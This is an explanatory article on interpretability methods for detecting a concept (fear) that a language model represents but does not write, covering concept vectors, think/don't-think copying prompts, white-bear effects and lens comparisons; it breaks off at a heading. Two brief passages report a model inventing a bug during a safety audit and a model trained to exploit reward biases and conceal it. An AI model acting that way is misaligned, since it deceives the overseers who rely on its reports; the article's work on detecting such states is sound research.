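# Probing a language model for a concept it does not say: fear as the example

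## What it means for a model to hold a concept it does not say

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which compute each word they write from long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn what information they contain and how the model uses it. Some of this research looks for concepts that the model does not write down. For example, a researcher tells a model to think about one thing while writing about another, then searches the activations for the first.

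Suppose a researcher tells the model to think about fear while it copies the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." The model copies it without a mistake. The researcher then applies a readout to the middle of the network. A readout is any procedure that turns activations into something a person can interpret. This one produces a ranked list of words, which does not include "fear", "afraid" or "terror".

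That hypothetical trial is based on a real one that had a different result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the same sentence, and "orange" topped the list at a range of layers. Over many such trials, the target word appeared in a substantial fraction but not all, so a list without it is an ordinary result.

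An empty list shows little on its own. The instruction may have had no effect on the activations at the points the researcher examined, or fear may have been present in a form that this readout cannot convert into a word. The model could have produced the perfect copy in either case, so the copy does not help to decide between them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude's vocabulary, for instance, "ook" and "edly" are separate tokens within "crookedly". For each token the model keeps a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B has 34 of them. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes an update and adds the update on:

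vector after the layer = vector before the layer + update

This running sum is the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, describes the two kinds of block that update it: attention blocks move information between token positions, and MLP blocks process information within one position. In the fear trial, the word "fear" appears earlier, in the instruction, so the concept can be present at "ook" only if attention moves it from there into the vector at "ook". The copying task does not require this.

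After the last layer, the fixed unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in W_U. To get a token's score, the model rescales the final vector, multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in that row, and adds up the results (a dot product). A higher score makes the model more likely to write that token next. At "ook", "edly" has to score highest, and in the citrus trial the readout had switched from fruit to "edly" by the final layers. This is why researchers look for unwritten concepts in the middle of the network.

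Researchers usually look for a direction in the model's activation space. In many experiments, a concept behaves approximately like a single vector whose dot product with the residual stream is large when the concept is active and small otherwise. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, obtained such directions for 171 emotion words. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character experiencing a given emotion, averaged the residual stream over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. When they multiplied the direction for "afraid" by the unembedding matrix, the tokens whose scores it raised most included "panic", "terror" and the fragments "trem" and "paran".

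This description is only approximate, because a model uses more directions than its vectors have numbers. The directions therefore overlap, and an activation unrelated to fear will still get a small score on the fear direction.

### Decodable, used, reportable, said

"The model had fear in mind" can stand for four different claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that fear is **decodable**, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations better than chance. In one test prompt by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports that someone is breaking into the apartment and that the phone is almost dead. The prompt never names fear, yet the "afraid" direction scores high just before the model's reply. To test whether such directions merely respond to alarming vocabulary, the researchers also took a cheerful message from a user whose pain has gone after a dose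 of the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. The score for "terrified" rose in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message.

Decoding can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it. On held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, it picked the right one of fifteen emotions 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and they suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data.

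Fear is **used** if changing it changes what the model does. Establishing this requires an intervention, such as adding the fear direction to the residual stream while the model reads about an activity and checking whether the model becomes less inclined to choose that activity over others. Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test with 35 emotion directions, but the effects they describe in detail are for emotions other than fear. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' Elo score (a rating computed from pairwise choices) by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

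An addition of this kind shows that the model can respond to the direction. To find out whether the model was already using it in a given prompt, the researcher has to remove or exchange the representation the model produced itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example with a language in place of an emotion. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. They then exchanged the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the first task depended on the direction, although it was readable in both. The model plainly drew on its knowledge of Spanish to continue the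 text, but in some other form. Whether a model uses a concept therefore depends on the task and on which representation of the concept is tested. In the copying trial, fear could be readable at "ook" and still contribute nothing to the copy.

A concept is **reportable** if the model would name it when asked, and would do so because the concept is there. The second condition is hard to establish in the fear trial. If the researcher asks afterwards what the model was thinking about, the model can answer "fear" by using the instruction, which is still in its input, whether or not fear was ever active during the copying. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets out stricter conditions. First, the description must be accurate. Second, it must depend causally on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Third, that dependence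 must not run through the model's own earlier output. Fourth, the model must have internally registered the state before describing it, though the paper acknowledges that its experiments support this only indirectly.

To meet the causal condition, the researchers inject a concept by adding its direction to the activations while nothing in the text hints at it. They then ask the model whether it detects an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at a well-chosen layer and strength. With no injection, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found moderate detection rates and no false positives across diverse prompts. Under a somewhat different protocol, with directions tied to single vocabulary words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named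 the injected concept on a majority of trials. But the Opus models usually failed to report a direction that the researchers had put there, so a fear direction that a model does not report may still be present in its residual stream.

Last, the model **says** fear if the word appears in its output. This is the easiest claim to check, though the researcher has to decide beforehand whether "dread" or a character with shaking hands counts. The word's appearance is also limited evidence about what the model represents internally. If the sentence about the painting had contained "fear", the model would have written the word just to copy the sentence correctly.

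### Three ways for fear not to surface

A concept "surfaces" when it appears in a stated place, either the output or a named readout. In the opening trial, fear surfaced in neither. The task required it to be absent from the output, but its absence from the readout needs explaining. People describe that absence with phrases like "fear did not come up", which cover three quite different situations.

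Fear may have been absent, but a readout covers particular tokens and layers, so the claim applies only to those. A transformer (the architecture of these models) can leave information at an earlier token and use attention to retrieve it when it becomes relevant, so it need not carry "fear" through every word of a sentence about a painting. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that would track a character's emotion at every token and did not find a convincing one. They suggest that such a state, if it exists, may be encoded nonlinearly or in what attention stores about earlier tokens. So even though the list at "ook" is empty, the model might still retrieve fear immediately if the next sentence called for it.

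Another possibility is that fear was present but the readout did not show it. There is direct evidence that this happens with grammar and layout, though not with emotions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the model correctly continued passages in the past tense while the word "past" never appeared in the readout. A separate probe for tense, which does not depend on the model having a word for it, moved by about six standard deviations on past-tense text. The same paper reports that Claude can break lines at roughly the right column with no number in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and number words appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. The information was already available, and the question brought it into a form that the readout could show.

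Something similar could be true of fear. A model might represent a general sense of threat that shapes its next words but doesn't match "fear" or any other single token. *J-Space* makes the general point that a word-based readout can entirely miss whatever the model represents in a format not ready for words. A miss can have many specific causes, some of which are testable.

The remaining possibility is that fear was present and something in the model kept it out of the output. Only this would be suppression. When a text is about something else, a concept that is active inside the model would normally be missing from the text anyway. Even if the readout at "ook" had clearly shown "fear", the model would still have written "edly", because the sentence it was copying made "edly" overwhelmingly likely. Nothing would have had to hold "fear" back. People call this suppression too early, I think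 because an instruction to think of fear, followed by a text without fear, looks like evidence of a struggle.

Evidence for suppression has to show that the model would have been more likely to say the word if some internal process had not intervened. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes close to a clean demonstration. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Then they deleted the direction for the implied concept, "France" in this case, at different depths of the network:

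- Deleting it late, at roughly 75 to 92% of the depth, made the model less likely to say "France" under either question, as one would expect if those layers prepare the word for output.
- Deleting it earlier, at roughly 38 to 54%, left naming largely intact, but the model failed to *avoid* "France" about five times as often.

So the model needed the earlier representation of France to avoid France. Deleting the direction for another concept in the same category equally strongly had a significantly smaller effect. The test covered 63 items, all of which the model handled correctly without any deletion.

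A fear version of the test would use a prompt that describes the break-in and asks for any emotion except the one the scene suggests. The researcher would then check whether removing the fear direction makes the model say "fear" more often. Without such a result, the claim that the model suppressed fear is a guess. That guess has even less support in the opening trial, because the readout did not establish that fear was there to suppress.

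### Representing fear and feeling it

These experiments concern the *concept* of fear, meaning information about fear that the model can hold and use. They do not test whether a model could feel afraid. The "afraid" direction illustrates the difference, because it is an average over stories about frightened characters. It also responds to other people's situations. In the Tylenol example, the user is delighted, and the rise in "terrified" reflects the danger the model has inferred from the dose. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on humans under the influence of an emotion, and stress that these do not imply any subjective experience.

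Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the citrus-fruit research, uses the philosophical distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is the capacity to have experiences. Anthropic considers its results relevant to access consciousness and says they do not show that Claude can feel anything.

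*J-Space* summarises a commentary on the research by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who expect the puzzle of experience to recede once science has explained in enough detail how conscious processing is functionally organised. Someone who ties consciousness to biology would regard the same experiments as almost irrelevant. They disagree about whether consciousness depends on how a whole system is organised or on what it is made of, and the presence or absence of a fear word at the top of a list does not settle that.

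## Asking a model to think of one thing while writing another

The model copies the same sentence about the painting whether the prompt tells it to think about fear, tells it not to, or does not mention fear. Any difference in the activations over that sentence must therefore come from the prompt, but such a difference does not show that the model obeyed the prompt. The word "fear" in an instruction can leave traces in later activations whatever the instruction asks for, and much of the experimental design serves to separate those traces from compliance.

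### The think and don't-think prompts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the copying task on nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contains a sentence to copy and a word to think about or not to think about. With fear as the word, his two main prompts would be:

- Write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Think about fear while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else.
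- Write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Don't think about fear while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else.

Lindsey drew the words at random from a list of 50, including "dust", "aquariums" and "secrecy". The list includes "sadness" but not "fear". A second list contains 50 everyday sentences, such as "The coffee shop was bustling with morning customers."

To measure how strongly the model represented a word, he first needed its direction in activation space, or concept vector. He gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. Then he ran the copying prompt and compared the activation h at each token of the copied sentence with the concept vector v, using cosine similarity:

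cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dividing by the lengths keeps a token from scoring high only because its activation is unusually large. Lindsey scored the same activations against the vectors of many control words unrelated to the prompt. Those scores form the baseline, and "aquariums" counts as present only if its score exceeds it.

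A fear experiment could not reuse his control list unchanged. The list contains "darkness", "ghosts", "shadows" and "shipwrecks", which are harmless controls for aquariums but probably have vectors that overlap with the one for fear. Including these words would raise the baseline and could hide a weak fear signal.

### What the Claude models did

In Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the network, the score for "aquariums" was high when the prompt told the model to think about aquariums. When the prompt told it not to think about them, the score was much lower but still slightly above zero. The high scores came in spikes on particular tokens, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in which tokens spiked across 16 random pairs of word and sentence. A researcher who looks for fear only at "ook" in "crookedly" could therefore miss a spike on another token.

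In every model, the concept's representation, averaged over tokens, was stronger under the think prompt than under the don't-think prompt or at baseline. In most models, it was also above baseline under the don't-think prompt. The gap between the two prompts was typically larger in the older and less capable models, so it is not a simple measure of how well a model controls its activations.

The gap usually opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the last ones. The older and newer models differed at the final layer, where the activation turns directly into scores for the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still above baseline there. Lindsey calls this a "motor impulse", as if the model were partly preparing to say the word. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept had faded to baseline by that layer. This is a silent representation, which is measurable in the middle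 layers but gone before it can affect the output.

Lindsey suggests that a more capable model may be more certain which token comes next, and that the representation of that token may overwhelm all others in the last layers. "Silent" therefore need not mean that the model is keeping quiet. Whatever the explanation, a search for fear at the final layer of a recent model could find nothing even though a search at an earlier layer would have succeeded.

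### Rewards, punishments and mere phrasing

Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model that it would be rewarded, or punished, if it thought about the word while writing the sentence. In other pairs of prompts, the consequence was that the user would be happy or sad, or would donate to charity or to terrorist organisations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that these incentives worked much as the direct instructions did for Opus 4.1, so the effect does not depend on the command "think".

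The punishment prompts have a flaw when the topic is fear instead of aquariums, because a threat of punishment is itself something to fear. If the fear score stayed high, the researcher could not tell whether the model had failed to avoid the topic or had registered the threat. Running the same threat with "aquariums" in place of "fear", and still scoring the activations for fear, would show how much the threat contributes by itself.

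Lindsey also tested whether the model was reacting only to the positive or negative wording around the word. In some prompts, the user remarks "I often think about" the word or "I don't often think about" it, or states that there is or isn't such a thing. In others, the model would be rewarded or punished if the *user* thought about the word. The difference between the positive and negative forms was far weaker with these prompts, or absent, so it matters that the prompt asks the model itself to do the thinking.

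These controls explain the gap between think and don't-think, but not why the don't-think score is above baseline, because all of them contain the word. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads (the units within an attention block) attend to the prompt fairly indiscriminately. They would carry a trace of any word in it to every later token, even without an instruction.

### Citrus fruits and mental arithmetic

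The citrus-fruit trial comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied the copying task with the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Researchers have to choose a concept vector beforehand, but the lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it can turn up words that nobody was looking for. In the citrus trial, the lens showed "fruit" in the middle layers, along with "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which describe the mental task itself.

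In another trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting. At "ook", the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In a third kind of trial, the model was told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the readout contained "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

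The arithmetic trial is better evidence than a trial in which the prompt says "think about fear" and the readout shows "fear". Neither "nine" nor "seven" is in the prompt, so attention cannot have copied them from it. The model had to compute them while writing about something else. "Orange" is weaker evidence of the same kind, since the prompt mentioned citrus fruits without naming oranges.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials under three conditions. In the "focus" condition, they told the model to concentrate on the target while writing. In the "ignore" condition, they told it that the target was irrelevant to the task, and in the third they gave no instruction about the target. For the categories and the sums, they counted a trial as a hit if the target was at the top of the list at any layer and any copied token. Even with so many positions where a hit could occur, the hit rate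 was about zero without an instruction. Under "focus" it was substantial and tended to be higher in larger models. Under "ignore" it was much lower but not zero.

A baseline of zero does not by itself show deliberate control, because the prompts without an instruction also lacked the concept. An appendix separates these two differences with a "mention" condition, in which the concept appears somewhere in the prompt without any instruction to use it. For categories and sums, the mention alone put the target at the top of the list on most trials. An explicit instruction to focus added only modestly to that.

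The appendix also has a "don't think" condition, with prompts such as "whatever you do, do not think about" the target. These prompts produced hits at roughly the same rate as simply mentioning the target. Only "ignore" brought the rate well below the rate for a mention, and it did so in every model tested. So the models could weaken a concept when the prompt presented it as irrelevant, but telling them not to think about it had little effect.

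The apparent conflict with Lindsey's results, where "think" scored clearly higher than "don't think" in every model, may arise because the two studies measure different things. A hit rate based on the top word at any layer and token counts a single spike the same as a concept that stays active through the whole sentence, while Lindsey's average over tokens distinguishes the two. Both measures are worth computing for fear, since an instruction might make the concept stronger without making it appear on more trials.

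Phrasing also affects the results. Gurnee and colleagues wrote five to eight versions of each instruction. In the character-counting task, where the results followed a different pattern from the other two tasks, Opus 4.5's precision ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the focus phrasing. A failure with one wording of "think about fear" is therefore weak evidence about the model.

When the prompt asked the model to hold both citrus fruits and farm animals in mind, the two concepts appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a sum mostly appeared at different tokens. When one was in the top ten at a token, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. The answer to the sum also appeared on fewer trials, 72% rather than 95%. If a researcher replaces copying with a task that needs intermediate results, such as a puzzle,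 those results may displace fear at some tokens.

### White bears

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes. They told some of them not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they said or thought of one anyway. This group still rang the bell repeatedly. When the researchers then asked them to think of a white bear for another five minutes, they did so more often than people asked to think of one from the start, an effect known as rebound.

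Gurnee and colleagues compare their "ignore" result to the white bear. They also looked at what else appears in the readout when a model fails to keep a concept out. In one trial, the prompt told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the sentence about the painting. "Bridge" and "damn" both appeared in the readout.

They repeated this with 40 concepts, made up of 30 famous named entities and 10 common nouns. For each concept, they tested an instruction to think about it and an instruction not to. They used both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained version of the same model, which was trained further to be an assistant. Both copied the sentence perfectly on every trial. With either model and either instruction, the concept was among the top five words at some copied token on nearly every trial.

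The two models differed in the other words that reached the top five. Under the instruction not to think about the concept, the rates were:

| Word in the top five | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

Under the instruction to think about the concept, neither kind of word appeared in either model.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model in some sense noticed its own failure. They found that "fail" and "damn" appear with the prohibition, and mostly in the post-trained model, but they point out that they have not shown that the failure causes these words. The model may simply associate being told not to think about something with failing at it, in which case it would produce "fail" even on a trial where it succeeded. This experiment can hardly distinguish the two explanations, because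 there were almost no successes to compare with. A better test would use phrasings that sometimes work and check whether "fail" and "damn" disappear on the trials where the concept does.

The comparison with white bears holds in at least one respect, because a prompt that forbids a concept leaves it more active in the model than a prompt that doesn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found this in open models too. For 17 kinds of concept, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from an activation how likely it is that the concept is present. They excluded any trial in which the model wrote the forbidden concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes still gave clearly higher scores when the prompt prohibited a concept than when it did not contain it.

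A forbidden concept may show up simply because the prompt names it, since Gurnee and colleagues got as many hits from mentioning a concept as from forbidding it. To show that forbidding a thought strengthens it, a study would have to find more of the concept under "don't think" than under a mention, and none of the three studies found that overall. In the Llama model, a concept that the prompt merely mentioned stayed easy to decode at the last token through the middle and later layers, while a forbidden one faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati had expected forbidden words to draw more attention than mentioned ones, but on average forbidden words drew slightly less, although they drew more in some attention heads in the middle layers.

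The copying experiments don't test for rebound, the most surprising part of Wegner's result, because they end once the model has copied the sentence. To test for rebound with fear, a researcher would need to add a second stage, in which the model writes freely after copying the sentence under "don't think about fear". The researcher would then count how often fear came up, compared with a model that had copied the sentence under "think about fear".

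### Two versions of "without naming it"

All the fear prompts so far contain the word "fear", which must not appear in the output. In another version of the task, the prompt describes a frightening situation, and neither the prompt nor the output contains the word. The two versions go wrong in opposite ways.

When the prompt names fear, a hit may only be an echo of the prompt, because attention can carry "fear" from the context to the readout whether or not the model follows the instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati used probes that give a score between 0 and 1. At the tokens associated with a concept, prohibiting the concept raised the score by up to 0.81 compared with prompts that left it out. The largest rise was 0.63 when averaged over all tokens and 0.28 at the last token alone, where it was concentrated in the first few layers. The effect was largest at the concept's own words, as we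 would expect from an echo. Probing only the copied sentence avoids the worst of this, but the mention condition shows that an echo can reach those tokens too.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also prohibited concepts by describing them instead of naming them, using phrases like "large mammal living in arctic regions" for the white bear. The probes still found the concept, with a rise of up to 0.53. They couldn't have been responding to the name, so either the model inferred the concept from the description or the probes responded to related words such as "arctic". A frightening scene poses the same problem, because a probe might react to "knife" or "scream" even if the model hasn't worked out that anyone is afraid.

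A miss, however, is harder to interpret when the prompt doesn't name fear. If the prompt says "think about fear" and no trace of it appears, we at least know what the model was supposed to represent, and under what name. If the prompt only describes a situation, the model may not have represented it as frightening, or it may have represented the danger in other words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of the second case, using the message about an overdose of Tylenol. While the post-trained model was still reading that the user's pain had gone, the top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With the safe dose, they were "safely", "safe" and "maximum". A search for "fear" alone might have missed that reaction.

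The model may also use the emotion of a scene when the word for that emotion is missing from the readout, as happened with the past tense. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same with the tone of a passage, whose name appeared at several positions only when the question asked for it. A model continuing a tense scene could likewise keep it tense while "fear" ranks low in the readout.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a model may store a concept it is told to think about differently from one that is actually in the text. They gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. This sharply raised "python" in the Jacobian lens. They also had a probe for Python code from which they had removed the part that the lens can read. Real Python code changed this probe's output, but the instruction hardly did. They found the same pattern for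 verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property.

None of these studies tested this with emotions. If fear behaves the same way, an instruction to think about fear would show up well in a list of words but poorly in a probe trained on frightening scenes, and the reverse could be true of a frightening scene. Success in one version of the task would then be poor evidence that the same instrument works in the other.

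Emotion words can appear in the readout even when the model hasn't been asked to think of them. During a safety audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and turned to inventing one. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where it changed course, before it had written anything related to deception. Gurnee and colleagues present this as a case study, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

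### A set of fear prompts

In the version that names fear, every prompt can begin with *Write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall."* and end with *Don't write anything else.*, so that only the words in between change.

| Condition | Words in between |
|---|---|
| No mention | (none) |
| Mention only | Fear is a common English word. |
| Think | Think about fear while you write the sentence. |
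| Don't think | Don't think about fear while you write the sentence. |
| Ignore | Fear is irrelevant to this task. |
| Reward | If you think about fear while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded. |
| Another emotion | Think about sadness while you write the sentence. |
| Unrelated concept | Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. |

The most important comparison is between "think" and "mention only". If fear is equally strong in both, the instruction to think has added nothing that the readout can detect, even if both are far above "no mention". "Don't think" should also be compared with "mention only", because only a higher score for "don't think" would point to a white-bear effect in the strong sense. The sadness prompt shows whether the readout responds to fear in particular or to unpleasant emotions in general, and the aquarium prompt shows whether it responds to any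 instruction to think. Each prompt needs several phrasings, and the whole set needs many sentences. Some of Lindsey's sentences, such as the one about lightning flashing across the night sky, are a poor choice for fear.

For the version that does not name fear, the copying request stays the same and a short scene comes before it:

| Condition | Scene before the copying request |
|---|---|
| Threat | A woman is standing ten metres from a bear, with nothing between them. |
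| Same scene, no threat | A woman is standing ten metres from a bear, with thick glass between them. |
| Another emotion | A woman is washing her dog's bowl. The dog died this morning. |
| Neutral | A woman is standing ten metres from a bus, with a bench between them. |
| Threat, fear named | A woman is standing ten metres from a bear, with nothing between them. She feels fear. |

The first two scenes differ only in what stands between the woman and the bear, just as the Tylenol messages differ only in the dose. If fear rises in both, the readout is probably responding to the bear itself. The last scene names fear explicitly to test whether the readout can detect it in this setting at all. The scenes describe a third person because a user who reports being ten metres from a bear may get safety advice instead of a copied sentence. The drawback is that any fear in the readout is likely to be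 fear the model attributes to the woman.

Two further prompts sit between the versions. They have no scene, and they describe fear in the instruction without naming it:

- Write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." While you write, think about what people feel when a bear charges at them. Don't write anything else.
- Write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." While you write, don't think about what people feel when a bear charges at them. Don't write anything else.

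As with "orange" and "seven", the model has to supply the word "fear" itself. A hit with the first of these prompts is therefore harder to dismiss as an echo than a hit with "think about fear", provided that a sentence that only mentions the experience, such as "Some people know what it feels like when a bear charges at them", produces hits less often.

Before using the prompts without the word, the researcher should ask the model in a separate conversation what the woman, or a person facing a charging bear, most likely feels. When Gurnee and colleagues tested sentences that imply a concept, they kept only those for which the model named the concept with a probability of at least 0.85. The question about feelings has to stay out of the copying prompt, because asking about a property can itself bring the property's name into the readout. The researcher should also decide beforehand which words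 count as fear, and score words for danger, such as "threat" and "unsafe", separately. The readouts should cover the tokens of the scene as well as the copied sentence, because working out the danger is useful for processing the text about the bear, but keeping it active is unnecessary for writing about a painting.

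## Reading the middle layers through the model's own vocabulary

Suppose a researcher has run the "think about fear" prompt and saved the activation at "ook" from a layer halfway through the network. The model normally turns activations into scored words only after the last layer, but the researcher can apply the same procedure to the saved activation.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes an activation h from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

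logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

*J-Space* tries this on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue sensibly, the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. From layer 15, the logit lens gave bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29.

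The logit lens detects concepts late because it treats a direction as having the same meaning at every layer. Later layers rearrange what earlier layers have written, so a middle layer may represent fear with a different direction from the final layer. Comparing a middle-layer activation with the unembedding row for "fear" can then give a low score even if fear is strongly present.

### The Jacobian lens

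The Jacobian lens translates the activation before scoring it. To find the translation, researchers work out how the final activation would move if they nudged the intermediate one slightly. For small nudges the response is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over many contexts, separately for each layer:

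J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The average covers about 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, every position t in each sequence, and every position t′ from t onwards. Because it includes later positions, a word can rank high when the model is disposed to say it at some point, even if it is not the next word. Gurnee and colleagues usually took the derivative of the second-to-last layer's activation, since including the last layer sometimes added noise.

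An example with two numbers in place of several thousand shows what J does. Let h = (0, 1), let the "fear" row of W_U be (1, 0), and let the "wall" row be (0, 1). Suppose that the later layers swap the two numbers, so that J h = (1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the scores are:

| Word | Row of W_U | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| fear | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| wall | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

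Both columns describe the same activation. At this layer the model stores fear in the second number, and the logit lens incorrectly decodes it as "wall".

One can also multiply W_U by J first, which gives each token its own direction at the intermediate layer, called its J-lens vector. For "fear", this vector is (0, 1). A researcher interested only in fear can compare activations with that vector instead of ranking the whole vocabulary.

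### What the averaging keeps and loses

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effects with effects specific to that prompt. In a story where someone runs from a bear, a small push along the fear direction might raise the scores of "fear" and "run" by 1 each. In a story where someone hides from a burglar, the same push might raise "fear" by 1 and lower "run" by 1. Averaging the effects across both stories gives 1 for "fear" and 0 for "run", which leaves only the word that the direction promotes in both.

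Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method because it separates what a model is ready to report from what happens to leak into the output in one context. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian lens averaged over as few as 10 prompts already beat the alternatives, and increasing the number of prompts to 1,000 brought modest gains.

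The same averaging can also hide a representation that the model is using. A vague sense of threat might make "run" more likely in one context and less likely in another, without consistently promoting any word. Its average effect on every word would then be small, and the lens would show little. J is also only a linear approximation to nonlinear layers, so the resulting list shows what an activation tends to promote but does not predict its effect in a particular prompt.

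On the spider prompt in *J-Space*'s Gemma test, "spiders" entered the Jacobian lens list at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top at layer 25. The word appeared several layers earlier than with the logit lens, though this is a single illustrative prompt.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens also puts a linear map between the activation and the unembedding, but the map at each layer is trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the copying trial, the final prediction at "ook" is "edly". A tuned lens that matched this prediction perfectly would therefore show "edly" in the middle layers too, and fear would not rank near the top.

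Gurnee and colleagues observed this kind of skipping on a prompt that leads the model to "red" by way of Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a constant that it adds regardless of the input, so it was hardly using the activation there.

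The researchers also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, beating the logit lens narrowly on two and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall. It found almost nothing on the two sets where the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, because the next token there gives no hint of the intermediate word.

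The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's actual next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst. So a lens that predicts the output well can be a poor choice for finding unwritten concepts. The tests of intermediate words favour the Jacobian lens in one respect, since every intermediate word was a single token. They also concern words the model needed for its answer, and a model copying a sentence does not need the concept of fear.

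The choice of lens can decide whether a search finds anything. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system scoring its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 of the Jacobian lens at the start of the model's replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared at the same positions with the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful in practice, because it recovers much of the same content in later layers.

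### Where in the network the lists become readable

In the Claude models, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. Its output is useful from about 38% to about 92% of the depth, after which it becomes a prediction of the next token. If Gemma's 34 layers followed the same proportions, the useful range would be roughly layers 13 to 31. Anyone searching a new model for fear should first find the useful range for that model.

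The noise in the early layers could mean that those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that they hold such content in a form that J translates badly, since J has to approximate more layers the earlier it starts. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, but they found a change at about the depth where the lists become readable. They fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it sat close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. They measured this without using the lens, so the boundary is probably not just an artefact of the lens. This still does not show that the early layers are empty, so the absence of "fear" at 20% of the depth is no evidence either way.

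### The J-space

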